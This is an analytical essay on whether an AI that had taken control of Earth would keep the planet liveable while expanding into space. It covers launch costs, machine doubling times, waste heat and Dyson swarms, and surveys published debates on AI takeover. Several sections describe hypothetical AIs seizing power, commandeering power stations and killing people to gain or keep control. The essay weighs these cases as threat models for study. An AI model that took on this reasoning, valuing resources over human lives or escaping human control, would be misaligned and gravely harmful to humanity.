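On Earth, air and water easily carry heat away from machines, but in space a machine can lose heat only by radiating it. Turyshev (2026), a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* that an orbiting data centre supplying its computers with one megawatt would need 2,500 square metres of radiators and 5,640 square metres of solar panels. Turyshev estimates the total weight at 34 to 59 tonnes.

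Getting that weight into orbit is expensive. A dedicated flight on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket costs about $3,360 per kilogram, according to Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*. Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, put today's cost at about $1,500. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules, or 17 kilowatt-hours, of energy, which costs less than two dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Most of the launch price is for the rockets, and reusing them would lower it. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that SpaceX's new Starship would cost about $475 per kilogram if each vehicle flew once, $93 if it flew ten times and $51 if it flew 25 times. However often it flew, propellant and ground operations would still cost about $13 per kilogram.

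In other ways, a planet's surface is a poor place for machines. Air and water corrode metal, gravity makes large structures heavy, and night and cloud interrupt the sunlight. In the online summary of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that a solar panel in almost constant sunlight in orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Bardi's comparison with a treeline depends on this difference. But computer chips benefit from being on the ground, where air can cool them, the atmosphere blocks most radiation and technicians can replace them. Solar collectors could therefore do better in space long before chip factories do.

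### How fast could machines double?

The time saved by Earth's head start depends on how quickly the industry can double. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated this in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They considered robots that can do all physical work, including making more robots, directed by cheap and plentiful AI. They tentatively estimated that the first doubling would take about a year with today's machinery.

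They reached this figure in two ways, one of which compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, manufacturers in the United States added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output could become new factories, the buildings and equipment would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, but the difficulty of building factories quickly would slow it down.

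The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also need new factories. Companies normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years, and a population that doubled every year would have to recover it in one. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace expensive human planning.

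One year is probably too fast for the first doubling. Some of what manufacturers make, such as food and medicines, can't be used to build factories, and some only replaces worn-out machines. The calculation also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two. Elsewhere in the same note, Davidson and Hadshar give the initial doubling time as "a few years".

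They expect growth to speed up as the industry gains experience. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. For robots, they expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in number. Suppose it takes three, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. All later doublings together would take less than another nine months, so most of the waiting would come while the industry was still small.

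Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the fastest possible growth on animals. They suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They also check whether Earth has room for enough robots to gain the necessary experience. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far, or about 30 doublings, which would be enough on their assumptions.

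This later speed is much less certain than the initial one. Experience curves describe how costs fall, but a cheap factory can still take a long time to build. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that a single type of equipment that improved slowly could hold up everything else. Animals show that something with a brain can reproduce quickly, but a fruit fly eats food that already exists, while an industrial system has to smelt metal and make chips.

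### What a smaller start would cost

Suppose that an AI sends a seed of N₀ machines into space, and that the industry there doubles every T years without further help from Earth. After t years it has

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

machines. Now suppose that the AI uses only a share u of Earth's resources, and that the seed shrinks in proportion. To catch up with the full seed, the smaller one has to grow by a factor of 1/u, which takes

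delay = T × log₂(1/u)

| Share of Earth used | Delay in doubling times | Delay if T is one year | Delay if T is one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.014 | 5 days | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 8 weeks | 1 day |
| 50% | 1 | 1 year | 1 week |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 23 days |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 46 days |

Using only half of Earth delays the industry's growth by one doubling time, and each further halving adds another. Leaving a tenth of Earth alone causes very little delay. Leaving 99 percent alone delays growth by several years if machines double yearly, but by less than seven weeks if they double weekly. The industry still reaches any given size later, but it loses anything that moves permanently out of reach during the delay.

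The calculation assumes that using more of Earth always produces a proportionally larger seed. If rockets are the bottleneck, mining more ore will not enlarge the seed, so leaving the ore in the ground does not slow expansion. But a seed can also be too small to work. If the smallest complete set of factories required 5 percent of Earth's resources, using only 1 percent would prevent the AI's industry in space from growing by itself, rather than just delay its growth.

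The gain from using Earth also shrinks as the industry in space grows. If that industry has N machines and Earth could add E more, adding them saves

T × log₂(1 + E/N)

If T is one year, the saving is a full year when the two are the same size, eight weeks when the industry in space is nine times as large, and five days when it is 99 times as large. If growth has sped up by then, the saving is even smaller. An AI that had left most of Earth alone until that point would gain little from Earth's factories and sunlight.

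Earth's rock could matter long after its factories have stopped mattering. Earth contains about half of the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so it could become valuable again to an industry that had started to run short of solid material.

### When the industry in space still needs Earth

Earth matters more if it supplies something that sets the growth rate in space. If using less of Earth makes growth 10 percent slower, each doubling takes about 11 percent longer. An industry that started with one gigawatt would need about 58 doublings to use the Sun's entire output. At one doubling a year, that would take 58 years, or almost 65 at the slower rate. Starting with a seed 1 percent as large would cause about the same delay.

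The loss is smaller if the dependence ends early. If the industry needed Earth for only the first ten doublings, it would lose about 1.1 years by growing 10 percent more slowly during that period, or ten years by growing half as fast.

Advanced chips are probably one such input, because they are light enough to ship but very hard to make. Suppose factories in space can make 99 percent of their own mass and must import the rest. If Earth launches 10,000 tonnes of these parts a year, the industry in space can add at most a million tonnes a year, and it cannot keep doubling unless Earth's exports double too.

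An AI in this position would have reason to keep expanding chip factories, power stations and launch sites on Earth even while most new construction happened elsewhere. Forests and fisheries near growing cities faced similar demand. The pressure would ease once factories in space could make the missing parts, so the number of doublings before then matters more than the date of the first launch.

### Taking Mercury apart

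*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) sets out a schedule for building a Dyson swarm from Mercury. The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Machines mine the planet and launch the material into space, where factories turn half of it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which allows faster mining.

The schedule depends on the assumptions that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes usable power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, and that making new collectors and moving them into position takes five years. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the first square kilometre of collectors supplies about 3 gigawatts. A tenth of this can lift 33 kilograms a second, since each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity, a seventh of what it would need on Earth.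 A year of lifting at this rate provides enough material for about 130 square kilometres of collectors.

Because the return is so high, the five-year wait is the main limit on growth. Power rises in five-year steps at first and then more smoothly. The machines finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. The planet would look almost unchanged for more than 25 years.

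Earth's part in this plan could be small. The first array's 3 gigawatts are about 0.015 percent of the power people use today. The figures imply that the swarm doubles roughly every eight months once growth is smooth. Starting with an array a hundred times smaller would therefore delay completion by more than four years, and starting with one a hundred times larger would bring it forward by about as much.

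Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show what known physics allows, and they describe the power supply in far more detail than the mines and factories. They assume that any task people can perform can be automated. If making the collectors took ten years instead of five, the same reasoning would stretch the project to 50 years or more. Their schedule also leaves out the time needed to develop the first automated factories on Earth and get them to Mercury.

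### How much industry can Earth hold?

An AI might prefer to let its industry grow on Earth for a while before sending a seed. Heat limits how far this can go without harming the residents. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space. The radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. If machines add heat equal to a share h of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the average temperature therefore rises by

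ΔT = 288 × [(1 + h)^(1/4) − 1]

where 288 is Earth's average temperature in kelvins (K). A warming of one kelvin is the same as a warming of one degree Celsius. Extra heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight warms Earth by about 0.7 K.

Balbi and Lingam (2024) used this model in *Waste Heat and Habitability* to ask how long a planet could support life while its energy use kept growing. Human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with about 238 watts of absorbed sunlight. The table applies their equation to the levels of warming they discuss.

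| Warming | Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Compared with human heat today | Doublings from today | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 K | 1% | 60 times | 6 | Significant climate change |
| 6 K | 9% | 510 times | 9 | Collapse of biodiversity |
| 12 K | 18% | 1,050 times | 10 | Large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals |
| 42 K | 72% | 4,300 times | 12 | Earth starts to lose its water to space |

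Energy use that warms Earth by 0.7 K would have to double only six times before Earth lost its water. That would take about 210 years at 2 percent annual growth. If energy use doubled every year, it would take six years, leaving people little time to notice the danger and respond.

The real warming would probably be greater than the table shows, because the model leaves out changes in the atmosphere. Warmer air, for example, holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam applied their equation to a forecast for the industrial regions of Europe and the United States, it gave 0.36 K of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. Greenhouse gases from human activity already add about 2.7 watts per square metre, slightly more than the 2.4 watts in the table's first row.

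The amount of warming also depends on the energy source. Nuclear reactors, fossil fuels and power beamed down from space all add heat that Earth's surface would not otherwise receive. Solar panels on the ground add less, because Earth already absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it. In this model, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 K, but by then the residents would already have lost the light and land they live on.

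Machines can tolerate more warming than people can. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that coolant at 40 to 60°C can keep modern chips cool enough to work. Earth's average temperature is now about 15°C, so 12°C of warming would make large regions dangerous for people but still leave plenty of air and water cool enough for computers. An AI that considered only its equipment would therefore have no reason to stop at a temperature safe for people.

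Stopping growth on Earth early would not necessarily delay an expanding industry much. Suppose that industry on Earth stops growing when it releases heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, although it could have continued to 9 percent. It gives up about three doublings on Earth. If it can complete those doublings just as fast in space, it loses no time. If each doubling takes two years in space and one on Earth, it loses three years. The heat limit slows expansion only while industry grows more slowly in space than it could on Earth.

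### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to compare Earth and orbit as sites for data centres. In November 2026 the United States communications regulator authorised SpaceX to deploy up to a million satellites for data centres. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, the company must start by November 2033 and have half of them in orbit by November 2038.

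Launch costs are still far too high for such satellites to compete with data centres on the ground. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching a one-gigawatt data centre with Turyshev's range of weights would cost $51–89 billion. Building an entire one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35–60 billion, according to van Berkel's *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Constant sunlight in orbit does not make up the difference, because electricity for the ground site costs only about $0.6 billion a year.

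Much cheaper launches could change the result. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), which describes Google's plans for computing in orbit, compares a current launch price of $3,600 per kilogram with a possible future price of $200. Parrack and Moorhouse estimated the five-year cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, including $25.6 billion for computing equipment in every case.

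| Location and power supply | Cost over five years, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| Earth, with its own solar panels and gas | 36.8 |
| Earth, off the grid with full battery backup | 42.5 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 |

In this estimate, orbit becomes competitive when launches cost about $100 per kilogram. The two cheapest cases assume lighter equipment as well as better rockets. All three orbital cases allow for failed chips, which nobody would replace. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, a data centre would lose about 38 percent of its computing power in five years.

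Turyshev's newest analysis is less favourable to orbit. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, reports that even at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, Turyshev expects computing in orbit to cost 19 to 29 percent more than on the ground. The two would cost the same only if ground electricity rose to about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what industrial users pay in states like Texas. Computing equipment is most of the cost in either place, so fairly small differences in assumptions about weight, repairs and lifetime can decide which is cheaper.

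Forecasts of when orbit will become competitive also vary widely. In February 2026, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Parrack and Moorhouse expected orbit to match the ground within three to five years if Starship's development stayed on track. In *To Boldly Go*, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) expect it to do so in the late 2030s.

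Higher costs can slow an expander's growth. If an industry reinvests everything it earns, equipment that costs 19 to 29 percent more takes that much longer to pay for itself. If the industry doubles every year on the ground, ten doublings would take two to three years longer in orbit. Under Turyshev's assumptions, a fast-growing expander would therefore keep building on Earth as long as it had good sites. In the cheapest case in the table, it would grow faster in orbit. Even then, existing factories on Earth could keep producing, because a population can expand into a new place without leaving the old one.

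Parrack and Moorhouse have not yet analysed the effect of more advanced AI on their forecast. They suggest that it could speed up the move to orbit, but that pressure to grow quickly could first lead to heavy use of Earth's oil and gas. Burning these fuels would give the industry a one-time boost when extra equipment was worth most.

The orbital data centres that companies are planning would also depend on Earth throughout their lives. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, estimates that each megawatt would need 5.3 to 9.0 tonnes of supplies a year, roughly a tenth of its original weight. More than four-fifths of the work on board would be planned replacement of ageing or outdated equipment. At that rate of supply, one gigawatt would need 5,300 to 9,000 tonnes a year. Tomaswick reports a figure of 12,000 tonnes from Turyshev's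 later analysis, which would take more than two Starship flights a week.

Some kinds of computing would move off Earth later than others. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. On the ground, dense cabling connects them, but in van Berkel's designs each satellite has laser links to only four or six neighbours. He concludes that running finished models in orbit may be feasible, but training the largest ones there is unlikely to compete with training on the ground. An AI that wanted to build better successors might therefore still need data centres on Earth after much of its other computing had moved.

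These studies compare equipment that people make on Earth and then launch. None of the designs includes a factory that builds new satellites from material found in space. Tomaswick expects orbit to have a clear advantage if such factories remove the need for launches, so today's prices are weak evidence about the later stages of an expansion. They are better evidence about the early phase, when most equipment would still have to come from Earth.

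Orbit may look more attractive to companies today than it would to an AI that had taken control of Earth. Companies are interested in space partly because new data centres on the ground can wait years for a grid connection and local people often oppose them. An AI that no longer needed anyone's permission could take over existing power stations and build wherever it liked, so it would have less reason to leave early.

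## Would an expanding AI pay what it costs to leave Earth liveable?

An AI that controlled Earth could keep it liveable by taking less from it, moving its growth into space sooner and letting sunlight past its solar collectors. Each of these would slow its expansion. Most people who have argued over whether an AI would accept this agree that it would lose only a tiny fraction of everything it could eventually reach, and that it would not accept even that loss without a reason. They disagree about how likely it is to have one.

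### Why a small cost can be too much

Yudkowsky argues that an AI could easily afford to spare Earth and still not do it, and he compares it to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. If Arnault gave away the same share of his $170 billion fortune as Earth receives of the Sun's light, he would give $77. He could easily send a stranger $77, but being rich doesn't give him a reason to. He also couldn't give $77 to every possible cause, because his money would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts. Yudkowsky accepts that billionaires give to charity, but he argues that they give to causes they care about, and that nobody can tell what an AI cares about from how much it owns.

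People could not count on earning their sunlight through trade either, because an AI would probably gain more by using Earth's sunlight for its own purposes than by trading for whatever people could make with it. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but he took for granted that both would go on existing. Yudkowsky points out that many horses were sent to glue factories after cars arrived, because their work was no longer worth the hay they ate.

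In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists other things an indifferent AI could gain, including the energy stored in living things. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning all the life on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy the ground receives from sunlight in a day. Even if that is right, sunlight would deliver the same energy in about ten days, so the gain would be small and come only once.

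Soares also argues that people who had just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another with different goals. He thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than watching them forever. One commenter replied that several AI guards per person would use little energy compared with human bodies. People would be most dangerous to the AI while it was still weak, and at that stage it might have a strong reason to kill them, whatever Earth's resources were worth.

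Yudkowsky and Soares compare people's position to chimpanzees' in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people like them and hardly anyone wants them dead. People want timber and farmland, and they can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up any land they already have. An AI could likewise use both Earth and space. The comparison shows that a habitat can disappear even if nobody wishes its residents harm. But millions of separate loggers and farmers clear the forests, whereas a single AI in control of everything could protect a place with one decision.

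An AI with modest wants would not necessarily be safer. People stop wanting more oxygen once they have enough, but they go on wanting other things. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI with many goals will have a use for more resources if even one of those goals can never be fully satisfied. Even an AI that wanted only a single car painted red could use resources to check the paint and guard the car. An AI that would be content with a few solar systems would still start by using Earth.

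### Would machines and people separate at a treeline?

Bardi argues that AIs might leave room for people without caring about them. He begins with a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in one flask with the same food, and one species died out. Competitors can still coexist if each does better in a different place. Grass, for example, does better than trees above the treeline, where cold makes it hard for trees to move nutrients between roots and leaves.

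Bardi looks for a similar boundary for machines. Solar panels work poorly under the clouds of tropical forests and monsoon regions, and at latitudes above about 60 degrees. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of Earth's ice-free land is poorly suited to panels but still decent for people to live on. He argues that AIs would have limited equipment and would put it in space, where sunlight is stronger.

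Bardi concedes that AIs could still cover the cloudier land with solar panels. The comparison with trees fails here because a tree cannot grow above the treeline even without competitors, whereas a panel still works under cloudy skies. Suppose that a square metre of panel takes 350 kilowatt-hours to make and turns a fifth of the light it receives into electricity. At a site that averages 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, it generates that much energy in one year. At a site that averages 100 watts, it takes two years, but over a 20-year working life it still generates ten times the energy used to make it. Machines could therefore multiply on land that Bardi assigns to people.

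The treeline argument is strongest for the period after machines can build factories in space and before space fills up. But early industry might have ruined Earth before that period begins.

A treeline also does not stop harm that spreads. Factories and power plants in the Sahara would add heat to the whole planet, including the temperate regions that Bardi leaves to people, whereas trees in a valley do not heat the meadows above them.

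Bardi also uses chimpanzees, but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks they have survived in African forests because people don't want to live as they do. That explains why chimpanzees still exist, but their endangered status shows that it does little to protect them when people want the trees for something else.

Bardi suggests that AIs might also keep the climate stable because living cells make some organic compounds better than any factory in space could. That would give AIs a reason to keep useful organisms, though not necessarily people, and only until someone built a better factory. In a passage he calls highly speculative, he also hopes that AIs will be merciful. That hope makes his forecast depend on what AIs care about, which is also the main point on which the other writers disagree.

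### What would it cost to let the sunlight through?

An AI that built a Dyson swarm between the Sun and Earth could keep Earth lit in two ways. Collectors could move aside before crossing the line from the Sun to Earth, or the AI could leave a band empty along Earth's whole path. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 5 parts in ten billion of the sky. Over a year it sweeps out a band covering about 4 parts in 100,000.

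These would be the gap sizes if the Sun were a point of light, but it is 109 times as wide as Earth, and Earth receives light from its whole disc. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, where Armstrong and Sandberg put their swarm, a gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across to leave the whole disc visible from Earth.

| Method | Share of the swarm given up, if the Sun were a point | Share given up, with the Sun's real width |
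|---|---|---|
| Collectors move aside | 5 in 10 billion | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| A band stays empty | 4 in 100,000 | 7 in 1,000 |

More collectors further out could catch the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth, which would bring the loss back down towards 5 parts in ten billion. Both methods also have practical drawbacks. Collectors that move aside need engines. An empty band needs collectors that hover on the pressure of sunlight, because anything in an ordinary orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per orbit. With either method, the AI would have to keep removing broken collectors that drifted into the gap, so one early decision would not be enough.

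A gap in the swarm would not be enough if the swarm made Earth too hot. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* explains that solar panels work less well as they warm up, so a swarm has to get rid of a lot of heat. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that only a sphere larger than Earth's orbit could keep its panels cool enough to be efficient and still let life on Earth persist. Even a sphere of that size would warm Earth. Peters's example, a partial sphere at a little over twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would turn 4 percent of the Sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3°C. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

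To keep Earth at a safe temperature, an AI might therefore have to give up much more of the Sun's energy than the sunlight that falls on Earth. Peters's 4 percent may not be the most it could take, since he chose the design partly to suit the available material. But the $77 comparison covers only the light itself.

Losing all of the Sun's output would be trivial to an AI that could travel between galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could still reach between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Losing time would matter more to such an AI than losing the Sun's output.

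### How many galaxies does a delay cost?

The expansion of space is speeding up, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. Nothing that leaves Earth today can ever get to a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Measured on a grid that stretches with space, this limit shrinks by about one light-year each year.

Von Hoerner's formula for a growing sphere, 3v/R, also works for a shrinking one. It gives the share of the volume lost each year as

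3 / (16.5 billion) ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds the loss to one part in 5 billion, or about three of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. The table applies these figures to other delays.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 0.01 |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| 3 years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 9 |
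| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 3 million |

An AI with slower ships could reach fewer galaxies, but a delay would lose it almost the same share of them. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could reach about 20 million galaxies and would lose 0.003 of a galaxy by waiting a year. This calculation depends on the standard theory of cosmology. If the expansion of space stops speeding up, there may be no limit on which galaxies the AI could eventually reach, and it might lose much less by waiting.

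Ord was writing about human civilisation, and advised against hurrying. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the speed of the ships, or the chance of success, by more than one part in 5 billion. An AI that applied the same reasoning to Earth might wait if living people had even a slight chance of being useful later, or kill them if they had even a slight chance of causing trouble.

### Could slight concern be enough?

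Replying to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that keeping Earth liveable enough for people to survive would delay an AI by "more like a month than a year". He put the total gain from killing people at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. On Ord's figures, a billionth corresponds to a delay of five years and a trillionth to about two days, so a month falls within Christiano's range.

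Whether a month is enough depends on how fast the machine industry doubles. By the earlier formula for delay, an industry that doubled every week could leave about 95 percent of Earth alone and lose only a month. An industry that doubled every year could leave only about 6 percent alone for the same delay. Christiano acknowledges that the delay is hard to estimate. But a patient AI with no rivals would lose only one part in 50 million by waiting a century, so its loss would be small even if the estimate were far off.

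Christiano argues that leaving Earth liveable would take so little of an AI's resources that slight preferences would decide what happened. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, avoiding harm to strangers and honouring gods that they doubt exist. He sees no reason to be confident that an AI would have no such concern for the civilisation that made it. But an AI might also have slight preferences that were bad for people, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a data centre.

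Soares replied that his essay was about an AI that does not care at all. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he thinks such an AI might build an improved imitation of humanity and discard the original. He and Christiano therefore disagree less about what an indifferent AI would do than about whether an AI that cared slightly would care in a way that kept actual people alive.

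In his notes on AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers AIs that act against their developers' intentions and seize effectively all power. He estimates that about half of the people then alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. He considers three causes.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
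|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth makes Earth unliveable | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people or do something as bad to them | 8% | 4% |
| The AI kills people to gain or keep power | not given | 5% |

The last figure applies to cases where industrial growth has not already caused extinction. In those cases, he expects the struggle for power to kill about a quarter of all people on average.

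Greenblatt thought there was an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together these give about a 70 percent chance that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough. He later became less optimistic, and put the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity at about 35 percent and the chance of near-extinction at about 25 percent.

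An AI might leave Earth liveable because of its own values or because of trade. It might one day meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each predicts that the other will do the same. Greenblatt bases more than half of his optimism on trade. Critics in the comments reply that a distant trading partner might accept frozen humans, digital copies or a zoo just as readily.

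*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a middle outcome in which people survive but never regain control of the future. An AI that learned from human writing might care about us roughly as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us would not let the octopuses die out if saving them took few resources and carried no risk.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is far more pessimistic. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, by the same authors, accepts that survival is possible but calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Nobody has observed a takeover, so all these probabilities are judgements about minds that do not exist yet. Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort and very speculative.

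### Does slight concern buy a slight share?

A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that caring a little about something does not mean spending a little on it. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. A galaxy may be a tiny share of everything an AI could have, but it contains about a hundred billion stars, and the AI might prefer to use them for something else.

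Two simple AIs show what is at stake. Let G be the number of galaxies an AI obtains, and let E be 1 if it keeps Earth liveable and 0 if it does not. The number w measures how much it cares about Earth. The first AI tries to maximise

G + wE

The AI accepts a year's delay only if w is more than 3, meaning it values a living Earth more than 300 billion stars. If it valued a living Earth as much as one star, it would accept a delay of about a tenth of a millisecond.

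The second AI gains less from each extra galaxy the more it already has. It tries to maximise

ln G + wE

A year's delay is now a loss of only one five-billionth to this AI, so it would wait a year to save Earth if w were any larger than that. If w were a millionth, the AI would care about 700,000 times as much about doubling its number of galaxies as about saving Earth, but it would still accept a delay of up to 5,000 years.

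Greenblatt answered that his argument does not need diminishing returns. By slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large that amount is. He calls what the reader described a slight preference, and agrees that the value of more galaxies could outweigh it. He expects the stronger kind of caring to be fairly natural, because people show it. Even people who try to do the most good would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

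Greenblatt's critics doubt that an AI would resemble people in this way. One thought that devoting a fixed share of resources to each concern suits humans and committees better than an AI that learned by pursuing rewards. Another argued that ignoring the size of what is at stake would make an AI worse at many other tasks. Greenblatt replied that an AI's preferences might be both strange and complex, so it would not necessarily value every galaxy equally. The preferences of the first AI above are easier to write down, but that is weak evidence about what training produces.

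An AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to Earth might still not save the people living there. It could have other weak preferences about the planet, such as restoring its ecosystems without humans or filling it with some other intelligent life. These would all take few resources too, so the small amount needed to save people would not be a reason to favour them over the alternatives.

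### Impatient and competing AIs

Only an AI that cares as much about the distant future as about the present would lose very little by waiting. If an AI valued each year 1 percent less than the year before, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of the future's value, which is 50 million times the fraction of galaxies lost. Greenblatt lists impatience as one of the cases in which slight concern would not be enough. He adds that impatient AIs would have less to gain from a slow takeover and would be more likely to accept a deal with people beforehand.

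Competition could raise the cost even more. Suppose that two AIs start with equally large industries and that both industries double every T years. One pauses for d years to protect people while the other keeps growing. If they then divide the available resources in proportion to their size, the one that paused receives a share of

1 / (1 + 2^(d/T))

If an AI paused for one month while an equally large rival kept growing, it would be left with 48.6 percent of their combined industry if the industries doubled every year, 33 percent if they doubled every month and 5 percent if they doubled every week. When growth is fast, an AI without rivals loses less from a delay, but an AI in a race loses much more.

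If both AIs paused, neither would fall behind, and each would again lose only one part in 60 billion. Each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, since a few days' lead could matter greatly to one side even if it added almost nothing to what both could reach. The formula exaggerates the danger if early size does not determine how much each AI gets, for example because the two have already agreed on a border.

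Greenblatt's remaining exception is neglect. Large organisations rarely get round to their smallest priorities, even those that need few resources, because someone still has to plan and manage the work. An AI might prefer people to survive but never act on it. He thinks this is unlikely, because an AI running a huge industrial expansion might handle small tasks better than human organisations do.

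### Saving people without saving Earth

Greenblatt gives different costs for saving people and for saving the place where they live, and the cheapest options preserve the least.

| What survives | Estimated cost to the AI |
|---|---|
| Digital copies of people | about a trillionth of its resources, perhaps less |
| People in shelters | well under a billionth; probably less than a month's delay |
| Earth's environment | probably under a billionth; less than three years' delay, and probably less than one |

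For the second option, he imagines the AI growing at full speed until it could build shelters, pausing only while it moved people into them, and then using the rest of the planet. Human bodies need little energy. At 100 watts each, 8 billion bodies use 800 gigawatts, about 5 parts in a million of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing people's food would take considerably more.

Keeping the environment intact takes longer because the AI would have to hold back from the start. If its machines doubled every year, an AI that accepted a three-year delay could use an eighth of Earth's resources and leave the rest. Leaving 99 percent alone with the same delay would require machines that doubled about every five and a half months. Greenblatt's estimate therefore assumes either fast growth or fairly heavy use of the planet.

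People might not regard the options that use fewer resources as survival. Greenblatt counts copying someone's mind and discarding the body as death unless that person would accept it after reflection. He expects an AI that respected people's wishes to keep them physically alive, since doing so would take so few extra resources. One of his critics thinks an AI might decide it knew better than people what they would eventually want, and copy them without asking.

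Other species have less protection still. Someone in a shelter might ask an AI to save the forests and whales outside, and an AI that respected human wishes might agree. But an AI that only wanted humans to exist would have no reason to save the whales. One commenter pointed out that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as people. Saving the animals would take more resources than saving people, because wild animals depend on whole ecosystems and cannot easily move into a shelter.
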